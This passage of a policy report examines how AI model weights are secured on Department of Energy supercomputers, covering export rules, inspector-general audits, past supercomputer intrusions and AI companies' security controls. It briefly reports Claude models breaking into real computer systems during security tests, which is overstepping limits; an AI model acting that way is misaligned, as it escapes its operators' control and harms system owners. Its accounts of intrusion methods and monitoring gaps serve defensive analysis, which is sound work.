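A license is likely to be necessary, however, if the engineer also works for a company on the restricted lists, or if the Chinese researcher is receiving the weights on behalf of one of the several Chinese universities on them. It may also be necessary if the weights contain technology that the Commerce Control List controls for another reason. For example, the list covers some know-how for the hot parts of gas turbine engines, which a model trained on a company's own blade designs could contain. The company would then probably need a license before the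 Chinese researcher copied the file, even in the United States. The regulations control only technology "required" for the listed product, so a general model with some engineering knowledge is much less likely to be covered.

Lawyers could still disagree about whether model weights count as technology or as object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but excludes object code. Weights look a little like object code because people cannot read them and they do nothing until a computer runs them. If they were object code, the researcher's copy would not be an export, but the engineer's download still would be. Harvard Law Review concludes that handing over weights probably is a release of technology, and quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who calls weights "the actual technology item itself". The 2025 rule supports this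 reading because it exempted some deemed exports of weights, which would have been unnecessary if sharing weights could never be a deemed export.

The engineer might also log in to Frontier and run tests without downloading anything. Remote use of software is not an export under the three older BIS opinions, but it would be under the theory behind the June letter. The opinions fit a chatbot customer better than this engineer, who can open the project folder and read the weights directly. For an EAR99 model, the company normally needs no license under either theory.

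The university team might promise to publish, then six months into the award accept a company partner's offer to fund the work in return for exclusive use of the model. Under a note to section 734.8, technology becomes subject to the regulations once researchers decide to keep it restricted or proprietary. A short delay to file a patent application does not count as such a decision. The copies that the two colleagues made before the decision were lawful, and the note does not make them unlawful afterwards.

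The status of those older copies is less clear. The note refers to the technology, not to particular files, so the cautious reading is that the engineer's copy in Munich came under the rules on the same day as the checkpoints in Tennessee. Sending that copy to a partner in a third country would then be a reexport from Germany, which needs a license whenever a direct export from the United States would. The other reading is that weights that left the country lawfully as fundamental research stay outside the rules. The two readings rarely lead to different results for an EAR99 model.

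If the team cancelled the planned release of a model above the threshold, the 2025 rule, or a new control like it, would have required a license for every destination from that day, where none was needed before. Cancelling also exposes the model to an "is informed" letter, which could not have applied to it before. The team should therefore record the date of the decision and which checkpoints existed then, especially since Orion deletes unused files after 90 days.

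If the team accepted a government request to withhold the model for national security reasons, the research would no longer be fundamental, just as if the team had accepted the company's offer.

Oak Ridge might not learn that the legal status of the files had changed. The investigator has to report changes in scope, but could reasonably conclude that there had been none, because the team is still training the same model on the same data for the same scientific purpose. The project would then keep its original export classification, which lets it share files with other projects and use the archive. Argonne's policy would leave the investigator to notice the change in legal status, and someone who had read only the two centres' documents would have little reason to suspect it.

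## Audits and recorded intrusions

User agreements, permission codes and screening rules set out how staff and users should handle a checkpoint. The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, checks whether sites follow rules like these. Details of several intrusions at research computing centres are also public. Little of the evidence from these audits and intrusions directly concerns Frontier or Aurora.

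### The fiscal 2024 security evaluation

In August 2025 the DOE Office of Inspector General published its fiscal 2024 evaluation, *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program*. Evaluators tested systems at 29 DOE locations. At six of them, the audit firm KPMG also graded the security program on a five-level federal scale. At level 1 a site improvises, at level 3 it follows its policies consistently, and at level 4 it also measures whether they work. Under federal guidance, only levels 4 and 5 are considered effective.

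The Inspector General withheld every site's name. The sites came from several parts of the department, including the science offices, so Oak Ridge or Argonne may have been among them. The results also do not single out supercomputers. Part of the testing supported the audit of the department's financial statements, and many of the examples involve workstations, printers, firewalls and business applications. The evaluators chose systems by judgment rather than at random, and warned that the weaknesses might not be typical of the department.

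Seven of KPMG's measures bear on whether somebody could copy a model unnoticed. The six sites appear in the same order in each row.

| Measure | Level at each site | Sites rated effective |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing people from taking data out | 1, 2, 3, 1, 3, 3 | 0 |
| Managing, logging and reviewing administrator accounts | 2, 2, 3, 1, 3, 3 | 0 |
| Screening people before they get access | 2, 4, 3, 1, 3, 2 | 1 |
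| Detecting and analyzing incidents | 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| Encrypting and wiping sensitive data | 1, 4, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| Phishing-resistant login, ordinary users | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Phishing-resistant login, administrators | 4, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5 |

Most of these sites were fairly good at keeping strangers out but much worse at noticing what people with valid logins did, which is the bigger worry for a checkpoint in a shared project folder. The zeros make the problem look slightly worse than it is, because a site at level 3 has the controls and uses them but doesn't measure the results.

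Some findings resemble the weak points at the two computing centres. At one location, system logs recorded too little to show whether anyone had authorized a change. Another had not separated the job of controlling access from the job of running the audit trail, so an administrator who misused access controls could also tamper with the record. A third had web servers and five file shares that let anonymous users open folders of sensitive information, the same kind of mistake as leaving a world-readable checkpoint in an open folder.

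The department was slow to carry out earlier recommendations, closing 19 of 63 during the year. It received 79 new ones, and 120 remained open at the end of the year.

Later audits have made less detail public. In *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), the DOE Office of Inspector General reported 33 findings for fiscal 2025, 13 of them repeats, but withheld the specifics as controlled information. It attributed some access problems to managers who had not noticed unnecessary access.

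A KPMG audit found that DOE had outdated contract terms and no complete inventory of its information systems, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's summary, *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026). Outdated terms can leave the laboratories' contractors working to old security requirements. MeriTalk reported that the Inspector General also warned in December 2025 that DOE had no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity. Such a framework could include a common rule on model weights.

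A 2020 review by the DOE Office of Inspector General appears to have covered both leadership laboratories. It lists its locations as Upton, Lemont, Richland and Oak Ridge. Lemont is Argonne's address, and the Oak Ridge site was probably the national laboratory, although the Office of Science has other operations in that town. None of the four sites had fully applied the department's rules on removable media, such as USB sticks and external drives, according to CyberScoop's *Energy Department watchdog finds research labs fail to secure 'peripheral' devices like USBs*. Officials at one site objected that the standards would cost too much, hurt collaboration or be out of proportion to the risk.

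A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary USB stick. But remote users cannot plug a USB stick into Frontier, so the finding mostly concerns staff who have already copied a model to a desktop computer.

### Audits of foreign access

The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General published a detailed audit of foreign access, *Followup on the Department of Energy's Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments Program*, in December 2019, before the department rewrote its screening rules. Auditors examined 534 visits and longer assignments from fiscal 2014 to 2016 at three laboratories and one headquarters office, all unnamed. FACTS, the department's database of foreign access, had wrong or missing information for 398 of the 534, or 75 percent.

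An indices check, which searches other agencies' records, was missing, late or expired for 36 of the 268 visits and assignments that required one. Thirty-five of the 36 were at "Site 4", which was almost certainly the headquarters office, because the auditors judged it against a security plan for headquarters offices. The remaining case was a late check at one of the three laboratories.

The laboratories' paperwork was much worse, with faulty FACTS records for 299 of their 408 cases. Site officials blamed unclear rules. The auditors saw no sign that anyone had gained unauthorized access, but if a checkpoint leaked, faulty records would make it harder to find out which foreign nationals had access that month and who had approved them. The audit gives no separate figures for people who only log in remotely.

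An appendix to the audit summarizes a 2013 inspection that does name one of the two laboratories, Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The inspection found that hosts there had not always kept track of the foreign nationals they were responsible for, and that counterintelligence officials had not ensured that required consultations were complete and on record before visits began. These findings are 13 years old and concern on-site visitors more than remote users such as those in Munich.

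Two newer audits by the DOE Office of Inspector General cover related safeguards. *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (August 2025) found lapses in how the department and its laboratories followed an order on staff ties to foreign governments. The order matters for checkpoint custody because laboratory employees, not outside users, hold root access. *Additional Actions Could Improve the Department of Energy's Pilot Vetting Process* (2026) recommended formal policies and more consistent reviews at the office that carries out research-security checks.

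### Oak Ridge, 2011

The department regards the danger as current. Ison (2026), in *Protecting American Innovation*, told a House committee in July that adversaries specifically target the national laboratories. Public accounts of three older cases are detailed enough to show how the intruders got in or what they were after.

On 7 April 2011, Oak Ridge staff began receiving emails promising information about their benefits. More than 500 arrived, a laboratory spokeswoman told Route Fifty (2011). Nearly 60 employees clicked a link in them, and malware got onto two machines through a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had not yet fixed, according to SC Media's *Department of Energy-funded lab silenced by APT attack*.

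The software lay dormant for a week, then began sending data to a remote server. Administrators noticed the transmission immediately, discovered that other machines were infected, and cut the laboratory's internet access on 15 April, according to Silicon UK's *US Nuclear Lab Stops Web Access After Phishing Email*. eWeek reported that the laboratory was still offline ten days later while staff isolated and removed the software.

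Thomas Zacharia, deputy director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, put the loss at a "few megabytes" of encrypted data and would not say what it contained. He had direct knowledge but was speaking early in the investigation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Oak Ridge National Laboratory* gives about one gigabyte and lists China as the suspected sponsor. One gigabyte would hold the weights of a model with only about half a billion parameters.

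The intruders seem to have reached business systems but not Jaguar, Oak Ridge's supercomputer at the time. Administrators detected them because office computers were sending data to an unfamiliar server. Such traffic would be harder to spot on Frontier, where large transfers are routine.

### Supercomputer access for sale

Between 2008 and 2011, a Pennsylvania man named Andrew Miller broke into computer networks and installed hidden programs that gave him root access, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts. He and his accomplices also collected login details to sell. Nextgov's *18 Months in the Slammer for Energy Supercomputer Hacker* (2013) and SC Media reported that in July 2011 Miller offered an undercover FBI agent access to two supercomputers at NERSC, the department's centre in Berkeley, for $50,000. The FBI had paid roughly $1,000 each for access to other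 networks, but it did not buy the NERSC logins and never obtained them, so the public record doesn't show whether they worked. A judge sentenced Miller to 18 months in prison.

Miller was selling access to the machines, but root access would also have given the buyer every project's data, even if the buyer only wanted free computing time.

Department records list 1,131 incidents from October 2010 to October 2014. Attackers gained ordinary user access in 106 of them and root access in 53, according to Help Net Security's *US Energy Department's systems breached 159 times in four years*. Ninety of these 159 breaches, or about 22 a year, were at the Office of Science, which oversees both leadership laboratories. Many may have involved minor machines, but the records do not show which.

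The totals became public only because a news organization requested the records, and the department blacked out most of the detail. *Hackers Entered Energy Department Computers More than 150 Times* (2015) reports that officials would not tell Nextgov whether the intruders had taken sensitive data on the power grid or nuclear weapons.

### European supercomputers, 2020

The 2020 break-ins are the closest parallel to an attack on Frontier or Aurora, because the intruders used real users' logins to move between shared research machines. Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, gives a first-hand account in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026). Bath's small supercomputer, Balena, had about 400 users.

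Many researchers log in to supercomputers with SSH keys, which come in pairs. The private key stays on the user's own computer, and the public key goes on every machine the user wants to enter. Protecting the private key with a passphrase is optional, and a supercomputer's administrators cannot tell whether a user has done so. Active researchers have accounts at many centres, and their folders often contain a list of the machines they use. An intruder who finds an unprotected key in such a folder can also see which machines to try it on.

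The attack appeared first in Germany and probably entered Britain through ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The Technical University in Dresden shut down its Taurus machine. The stolen logins seem to have belonged to university staff in Canada, China and Poland, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security team at EGI, a European research-computing federation, described the attacker as "hopping from one victim to another" with these logins. EGI (2020) had no evidence that its own data centres were affected.

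Staff at one British centre worked out that the intruder had gained root access, and found a second program, probably for altering log files. Some affected machines were mining cryptocurrency, which Davenport and others suspected was camouflage. On 19 May, Davenport told the university's leadership that there was no evidence "either way" on whether the intruders had taken anything.

ARCHER replaced every password and key. Bath took Balena offline on 13 May and made everyone who had used it during the attack change their passwords. It reopened Balena on 22 May without knowing how the intruder had gained root access, so it could not be sure that its updates had fixed the vulnerability. Six years later, Davenport wrote that researchers outside classified circles still did not know how the intruder had gained that access. Bath already had a rule against keeping sensitive data on Balena, which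 limited what the intruder could have found there. Bath's next supercomputer has two sets of login nodes, so staff can update one while users work on the other.

Multi-factor login on Frontier and Aurora would have slowed this attack, because a stolen key alone should not be enough to log in. It helps less if the intruder controls the user's computer and waits for the user to log in. It also does not protect copies of a jointly trained model at other sites.

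### How little a clean record proves

All three cases happened before 2023, when Together AI's partners trained language models on Summit, so they offer no direct evidence about the theft of large models. A lack of public reports of weights stolen from a department facility would not be very reassuring either.

A short calculation shows why. Let *p* be the probability, before looking for reports, that somebody has stolen a checkpoint, and let *q* be the chance that such a theft would become public. If there are no reports and no false alarms, the probability of a theft becomes

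p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

Suppose the probability of a theft is 10 percent before considering the record. If a theft would have an 80 percent chance of appearing in the record, a clean record cuts that probability to about 2 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, the probability only falls to about 9 percent. These inputs are illustrative, but the result depends heavily on the chance that a theft would be recorded, and there are good reasons to think that chance is low.

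For a theft to become public, someone has to notice it, trace it to the facility and disclose it. Even if each step had a 50% chance, *q* would be one in eight. A theft is hard to notice because copying a file leaves the original in place. Argonne states in its policy that it keeps no audit trail for access to data, and the tool that British staff found in 2020 suggests that an intruder with root access may erase any logs that exist. A theft is hard to trace because several people usually hold copies, some of them at other institutions. Disclosure is limited because the department blacked out its incident records and the Inspector General withholds site names.

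A better argument that thefts have been rare is that thieves had little motive, since most of the models that outside teams trained were small by commercial standards and would have sold for little. This is a reason to set *p* low for past projects, but it is not evidence of how well the files were protected. It also would not apply to a model trained on veterans' health records, or to one that a company had tuned on private designs.

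The published audits do not establish whether the centres that run Frontier and Aurora could reconstruct a theft. A direct test would be more informative than waiting for a report. With the laboratories' permission, an evaluator could put a dummy checkpoint in an ordinary project folder on each machine, copy it out through another project member's account, and ask the administrators a month later who had read the files.

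## Comparison with company clusters and jointly funded machines

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has already planned something close to the dummy-checkpoint test. In October 2024 it listed the security measures it meant to adopt, including planting fake model weights on its own systems and watching for anyone who touched them. The list is on the page for its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which commits the company to tying the strength of a model's safeguards to what the model can do.

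Companies like Anthropic keep some of the world's most valuable unreleased models on clusters that they own or rent. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). These clusters are a useful comparison for Frontier and Aurora, but the available evidence is different. The two public centres publish their contracts and default settings but little about what they do in practice, whereas the companies publish their intentions, and sometimes their mistakes, but almost none of their settings.

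### What the companies have promised

In its 2024 list, Anthropic aimed to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights", the kind of access administrators have at Oak Ridge and Argonne. An employee who needed the weights would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a physical security device and get approval. The permission would be temporary and as narrow as possible. Researchers would do their daily work with tools that didn't give them direct access to the weights. The company also planned to collect its security logs in one place, set automatic alerts on access to weights, hire outside teams to simulate attacks by insiders, and search its offices for surveillance devices.

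Anthropic called the list non-binding and said many of the measures were already in place. When it first applied its stricter security standard, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 controls, including two-person authorization for access to weights and a limit on how fast data could leave its systems.

A limit on outgoing data works because model files are large. Copying the 800 gigabytes of a 400-billion-weight model takes about 13 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second, but about 22 hours at 10 megabytes a second, which gives somebody time to notice. These speeds are only examples, because Anthropic did not publish its limit. Oak Ridge and Argonne could not easily adopt this measure, because their users come to produce large files and often need to take them home.

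OpenAI described similar controls in a June 2024 account of its research infrastructure. Several people had to approve access to the storage that held research weights, the storage was not openly reachable from the internet, and the research network could send data only to approved destinations. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, also requires stronger security as a model's capabilities become more dangerous.

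Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, using a scale from the research institute RAND. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Google DeepMind meant these recommendations for the whole industry, since one developer's precautions achieve little if a thief can take an equally capable model from another. By that logic, the security of a government supercomputer also matters to the companies once that machine hosts a model about as capable as theirs.

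A California law that took effect in January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made some of this disclosure compulsory. The largest developers must publish a framework that covers several topics, including how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized copying by insiders and outsiders. They may redact details that would help an attacker. The law thus covers the security of unreleased weights, which the Department of Energy's user agreements leave out. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so an ordinary award on Frontier or Aurora would not bring a team under it.

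### The insiders left out

Anthropic's stricter standard, ASL-3, is meant to stop non-state attackers from stealing weights, according to ETO AGORA's summary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. In May 2025, eight days before first applying the standard, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers it covers. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but a new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

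The exclusion weakens the contrast with the public centres. The person most able to take a checkpoint from a shared folder on Frontier is a project member with permission to read it. The nearest equivalent at a company is an employee with approved access to weights and the skill to misuse it, and Anthropic did not promise to stop that person under the revised ASL-3. Anthropic would probably still have an advantage, because fewer people would have such access and the company would have logs of what they did, but these are the parts of its plan that are hardest for outsiders to check.

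Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026 and has updated it three times, most recently in May. Under the new version, the company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports. The 2024 list describes what Anthropic intended two years ago, not its present obligations.

### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic planned to hire outside experts to attack its systems, but its policy page does not include their findings. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of Anthropic's board, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

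Such a review need not examine weight security closely, because the reports cover many other topics. The contents list of one Anthropic Risk Report places "Model weight security" under safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and the next heading begins on the same page. The passage is therefore at most a page long, although Anthropic may discuss security elsewhere in the report.

The second Risk Report, from August 2026, is better evidence of practice because it includes embarrassing facts. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable at the time. The route stayed open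 for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was exposed for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights.

This incident supports the companies' approach in one respect. The contractors could use the model but never had the file, so Anthropic could cut them off completely. A project member who copies a checkpoint from Frontier keeps a working model even if their account is closed. But Anthropic's monitoring seems to have missed the misuse for weeks, and it ended only because of a tip.

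The same report disclosed that safety filters had been missing from some contractor traffic for eleven months before Anthropic noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The filters block dangerous answers and do not protect weights, but the gap shows that a safeguard can be absent for nearly a year even at a company that describes its safeguards in detail.

Companies also depend on outside parties to contain their models. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes them to a misconfigured test environment that was run by a third party and had internet access. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by early September. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which it had deliberately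 given the model internet access. None of these incidents was a theft of weights, but a network limit on a company's own cluster does not restrict a tester's machines.

Less is documented about other companies. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public, who did not learn of the incident for more than a year. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets. They alleged that over about a year the engineer had pasted material from internal files into a notes program, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files concerned chips and supercomputing software, not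 model weights.

Companies have little legal reason to report a theft of weights by itself. Under the California law, a developer must report unauthorized copying of a frontier model's weights if it results in death or injury. Anthropic's disclosures were partly voluntary, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) welcomed how much new information the company revealed without being required to. The absence of publicly reported thefts is therefore weak evidence that a cluster is secure, whether it is private or public.

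### Clusters that companies rent

Many AI companies train on hardware that belongs to a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle. The provider's engineers control the building, the machines and the software that divides the machines among customers. The provider has the same custodial role as UT-Battelle at Oak Ridge, but its contract is with the company that owns the model.

A customer who encrypts stored checkpoints has the same weak point as a team on Aurora, because a running job needs the key. Confidential computing, a newer method, reduces that exposure. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory outside the chip and produces a signed record of the software it is running, so the customer can withhold the key until the record is verified. Recent NVIDIA GPUs support this, but companies seldom disclose whether they use it for large training runs, where any loss of speed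 is expensive.

Some providers have also blocked their own staff from accessing customers' machines. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can log in to a customer's running machine. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no way around this, but it did not check whether every server in use conforms to the design. Neither leadership computing facility has published a similar review of its administrators' access.

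Amazon's storage service encrypts new files automatically, but it logs file reads only if the customer turns logging on. A start-up that overlooks the setting would have about as much trouble tracing a stolen checkpoint as a team on Aurora.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's ASL-3 exclusion covers a provider's employees. They can touch the machines but have no authorized access to the weights, so the standard could be read as requiring protection against them. They could also be read as excluded insiders, because they have access to the systems that process the weights. Readers of the policy have argued for both interpretations. The answer matters because a company that rents its cluster has many more people in this position than on its own research team.

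### The systems side by side

The table compares the two public machines with company clusters. The company columns are based mostly on statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and the cloud providers, and no company has to follow all of the practices listed.

| | Frontier | Aurora | Company's own cluster | Rented cloud cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account holders | Members of 51 INCITE projects in 2026, plus ALCC and reserve projects, from many employers | Members of 36 INCITE projects, plus ALCC, reserve and APEX projects | The company's staff and some contractors; numbers unpublished | The customer's staff; the provider's staff run the hardware |
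| Administrators | Some staff and vendor personnel can open any file | Staff with root access can open any file | Anthropic planned temporary, approved access only | Varies; some designs give the provider's staff no login |
| Logging | Staff may record and audit users' actions; no promise to log every read | Policy states that there is no audit trail for data access | Anthropic planned central logs and alerts on access to weights | The customer can log every read but may have to turn this on |
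| Encryption | In transit for sensitive projects; no requirement on disk | None on disk | Not mentioned for weights in Anthropic's 2024 list | On disk by default at the largest providers |
| Nationality rules | Federal screening, plus Oak Ridge's own ban on some nationalities | Federal screening | Export law; the company decides the rest | Export law; some services use only US citizens as operators |
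| Disclosure to government | Users consent to inspection of any file; broad federal rights in data from free projects | The same notice; similar rights in free projects | On legal demand, or by choice | On legal demand to the customer or the provider |
| Duty to publish | Best efforts to publish results, unless the user pays in full or qualifies for industrial terms | Free use is for work that users intend to publish | None for models; large developers must publish safety frameworks | As for the customer |
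| What the public can verify | Award lists, contract forms, default settings, audits without site names | The same | Company statements, disclosed lapses and occasional outside reviews | Provider documentation and design reviews, but not the customer's settings |

The biggest difference is who holds an account. Anthropic employs and can dismiss the people who work with its weights, and it can give them tools that never expose the weights file. An INCITE project may include staff from a French university, a start-up and a national laboratory, who answer to three employers but can normally all read the same folder.

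The public machines are better set up than company clusters to control access by nationality. Argonne records the citizenship of every applicant, so it could probably have complied with an order like the June 2026 letter to Anthropic by suspending particular accounts rather than everyone's. Company staff also face less uniform screening. US law generally bars employers from rejecting permanent residents because of their citizenship, while the Department of Energy screens them as foreign nationals.

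The public centres do better in the last row than their security record might suggest. Anyone can look up the default permissions on Orion or learn that Argonne keeps no audit trail, and a careful team can act on that information, whereas outsiders cannot find the equivalent settings at OpenAI.

### Whether open science needs the same protection

The argument for lighter protection on public machines is that a thief would gain little and strict controls would greatly disrupt research. Most users intend to publish, many fine-tune models that anyone can download, and the allocations are too small to train a rival to the leading commercial models. A job that runs in 12-hour segments has to reread its checkpoint each time it restarts, often at night, so requiring a second person to approve every read would stall it. Researchers also need to open the weights to study them. Axios' *Reflection AI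 to power Genesis Mission* (2026), about a deal under which Reflection AI, a developer of downloadable models, will supply the national laboratories, quotes a supporter as saying, "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model."

The companies' own frameworks support this argument. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all scale security to a model's capability, so none of them would give a protein model the same safeguards as a frontier chatbot just because both ran on GPUs.

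The opposing argument is that a site hosting a single dangerous or private model has to protect everything its projects share to the standard that model requires, even if the typical model needs less. Projects on Frontier share administrators, vendor personnel, login nodes and a file system, so an intruder who gains root access through the least careful project can read the most sensitive one's files. A project with a small allocation can still involve a valuable model, because a company can upload a private model it trained elsewhere and use the award to fine-tune it.

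The strength of this second argument depends on whether the site can separate projects. Oak Ridge largely can, by using its protected enclave. It therefore needs a rule assigning sensitive models to the enclave, instead of applying Anthropic's controls to all of Frontier, but the present rules have no category for model weights. Argonne has no enclave, so the argument for a higher general standard is stronger there.

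Even open models have a period before release when secrecy may matter. Arcee AI, an American developer that publishes the weights of all its models, notes in *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) that institutions running open models still need permissions, sandboxing and audit logs. The company is mainly concerned with what a model may do on the laboratories' systems, but a laboratory that keeps good logs for that reason could also use them to trace a copied checkpoint.

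### Equinox and Solstice

The argument from small allocations will be harder to make at Argonne. In October 2025 the Department of Energy, Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle announced two AI machines (Argonne National Laboratory, *Argonne Expands Nation's AI Infrastructure With Powerful New Supercomputers and Public-Private Partnerships*). Equinox will have 10,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Solstice will have 100,000. Both will be used to train "new frontier models and reasoning models for open science".

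A rough calculation shows the change in scale. Lockwood, whose public notes track large supercomputers, lists the chips as NVIDIA's B200, which has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If training runs at a third of peak, as it roughly does on Frontier, Solstice would deliver

100,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓ ≈ 7.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

At that speed, all of Solstice would take about 77 days to do the computing that Epoch AI estimated was used to train xAI's Grok 4. All of Frontier would take about three years. A million Frontier node-hours, a large INCITE award, equals about seven and a half hours on all of Solstice. Equinox, a tenth the size of Solstice, would take a little over two years to match the Grok 4 estimate and about two months to match the computing used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

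As far as the public record shows, nobody outside the partnership has trained a model on either machine yet. Verdict reported that Argonne expected Equinox to be running in the first half of 2026, but in mid-2026 ALCF's *Genesis Mission* page described both systems as "still in early stages of development". Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reported on 20 November that Lux at Oak Ridge was the first machine to go live under the Genesis Mission, the department's AI program for science. Lux is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the department and the chipmaker AMD (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*).

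The announcements are vague about who may train on the Argonne machines. Paul Kearns, Argonne's director, spoke of preparing "thousands of researchers" to use them. The department's partners may also get time, because the arrangement involves "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry". The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the older arrangement, in which the department "operates and allocates access to" Frontier and Aurora, and companies apply for time like everyone else.

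The phrase about shared computing power could mean that Oracle sells part of Solstice to its own customers, that NVIDIA trains its own models there, or only that company engineers help with scientific projects. The first two would put private commercial models on a machine at a national laboratory. For anyone with a checkpoint to protect, the missing terms are these:

- who owns each machine, and whose employees have root access;
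- how much of the computing time goes to companies, and at what price;
- whether companies may train models there that they do not intend to publish;
- who owns the weights, and whether the government gets the same unlimited rights as it does in free work on Frontier;
- which user agreement and which foreign-national rules apply;
- how long files stay on the system, and who deletes them.

The department did not disclose what the project would cost or when Solstice would arrive, according to E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*.

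Who owns and operates the machines probably matters most. Lockwood describes Lux and Solstice as Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI) supercomputers. If Oracle runs Solstice like its other data centres, its staff could hold the administrator rights that ALCF's staff hold on Aurora, and ALCF's data policy might not bind them. Argonne might then be only a customer of a machine on its own campus. If Argonne runs Solstice as a user facility, the existing agreements, default settings and screening rules would presumably carry over, including the exemption from enhanced topic review, which might not cover a commercial cloud service in the same building.

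Either arrangement could be secure, and Oracle might well offer better logging than Aurora has. But a university that wanted to train a confidential model on Solstice could not tell from public documents whose rules would apply.

### The Genesis Mission order

The executive order that created the Genesis Mission in November 2025 directs the Department of Energy to build a shared platform for scientific AI. The platform would combine the laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud systems able to train large models, and would give users access to datasets, including proprietary ones. The department aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

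The order requires the department to set policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets for work done under the mission. Outside collaborators who use the department's data, models or computers must meet uniform cybersecurity standards, and the department must vet everyone who seeks access. These requirements are close to the custody terms missing for Solstice, so the order at least makes the department responsible for writing them. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) overview page and ALCF's page describe the platform but not the resulting policies.

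The order also mentions cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), which are different from user agreements, as one way to work with companies. Federal law lets the parties to a CRADA keep information the work produces confidential for up to five years, even if government scientists helped produce it. A company could therefore train a model with laboratory scientists and keep the weights private for a time. The paid user agreement for Frontier does not allow this combination. Whether the Solstice partners have signed a CRADA is not public.

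### The planned consortium

Congress had already asked for shared models in the July 2025 budget law. One section instructs the department to form a consortium with industry to prepare the laboratories' data for AI and develop "self-improving AI models for science and engineering". The models must then be made available to the scientific community, partly through cloud services. This requirement could mean releasing the weights for anyone to download, but a service that lets scientists query the models while the weights stay private would also seem to satisfy it.

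In its *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), issued in November, the Department of Energy asked companies and researchers how to set up the consortium. It asked which invention and data rights would help AI development, and whether its standard terms on those rights were an obstacle. It also raised the possibility of using "other transactions", agreements that fall outside the usual rules for federal grants and purchasing. These could let the department negotiate ownership of each model separately. An AI company might then get much better terms than a university gets on Frontier, and other participants might not learn what those terms were.

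The request covers the security of the participants in more detail than the security of the models. It bars any "entity of concern", a legal category that includes companies linked to China's military. Participants must warn the department in advance about new investors from countries of concern, changes to their boards and certain foreign debts. They must also update disclosures of foreign ties within 15 business days of a change. The department may remove a person or company, and nobody can appeal its decision.

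These checks address the risk of a hostile government gaining influence over a whole company, which the screening of individual users on Frontier largely misses. They don't determine who within an approved company can open a checkpoint. None of the department's questions mentions weights or checkpoints, although one is about how to govern shared data, models and computing infrastructure.

The department created the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026. In October, eleven companies pledged it $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). NVIDIA promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. A team using a company's credits would probably train its model on that company's hardware or a cloud provider's. The checkpoints would then never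 be stored on government systems, so the department's file permissions and consent notices would not apply to them.

Companies are far more common in this program than on the leadership machines. Wilkinson reported that they outnumbered universities and laboratories in the first 278 team awards, whereas only 13 of the 75 INCITE projects for 2026 have a company investigator. The number of team awards had reached 297 by October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Large teams had to include a private partner to apply.

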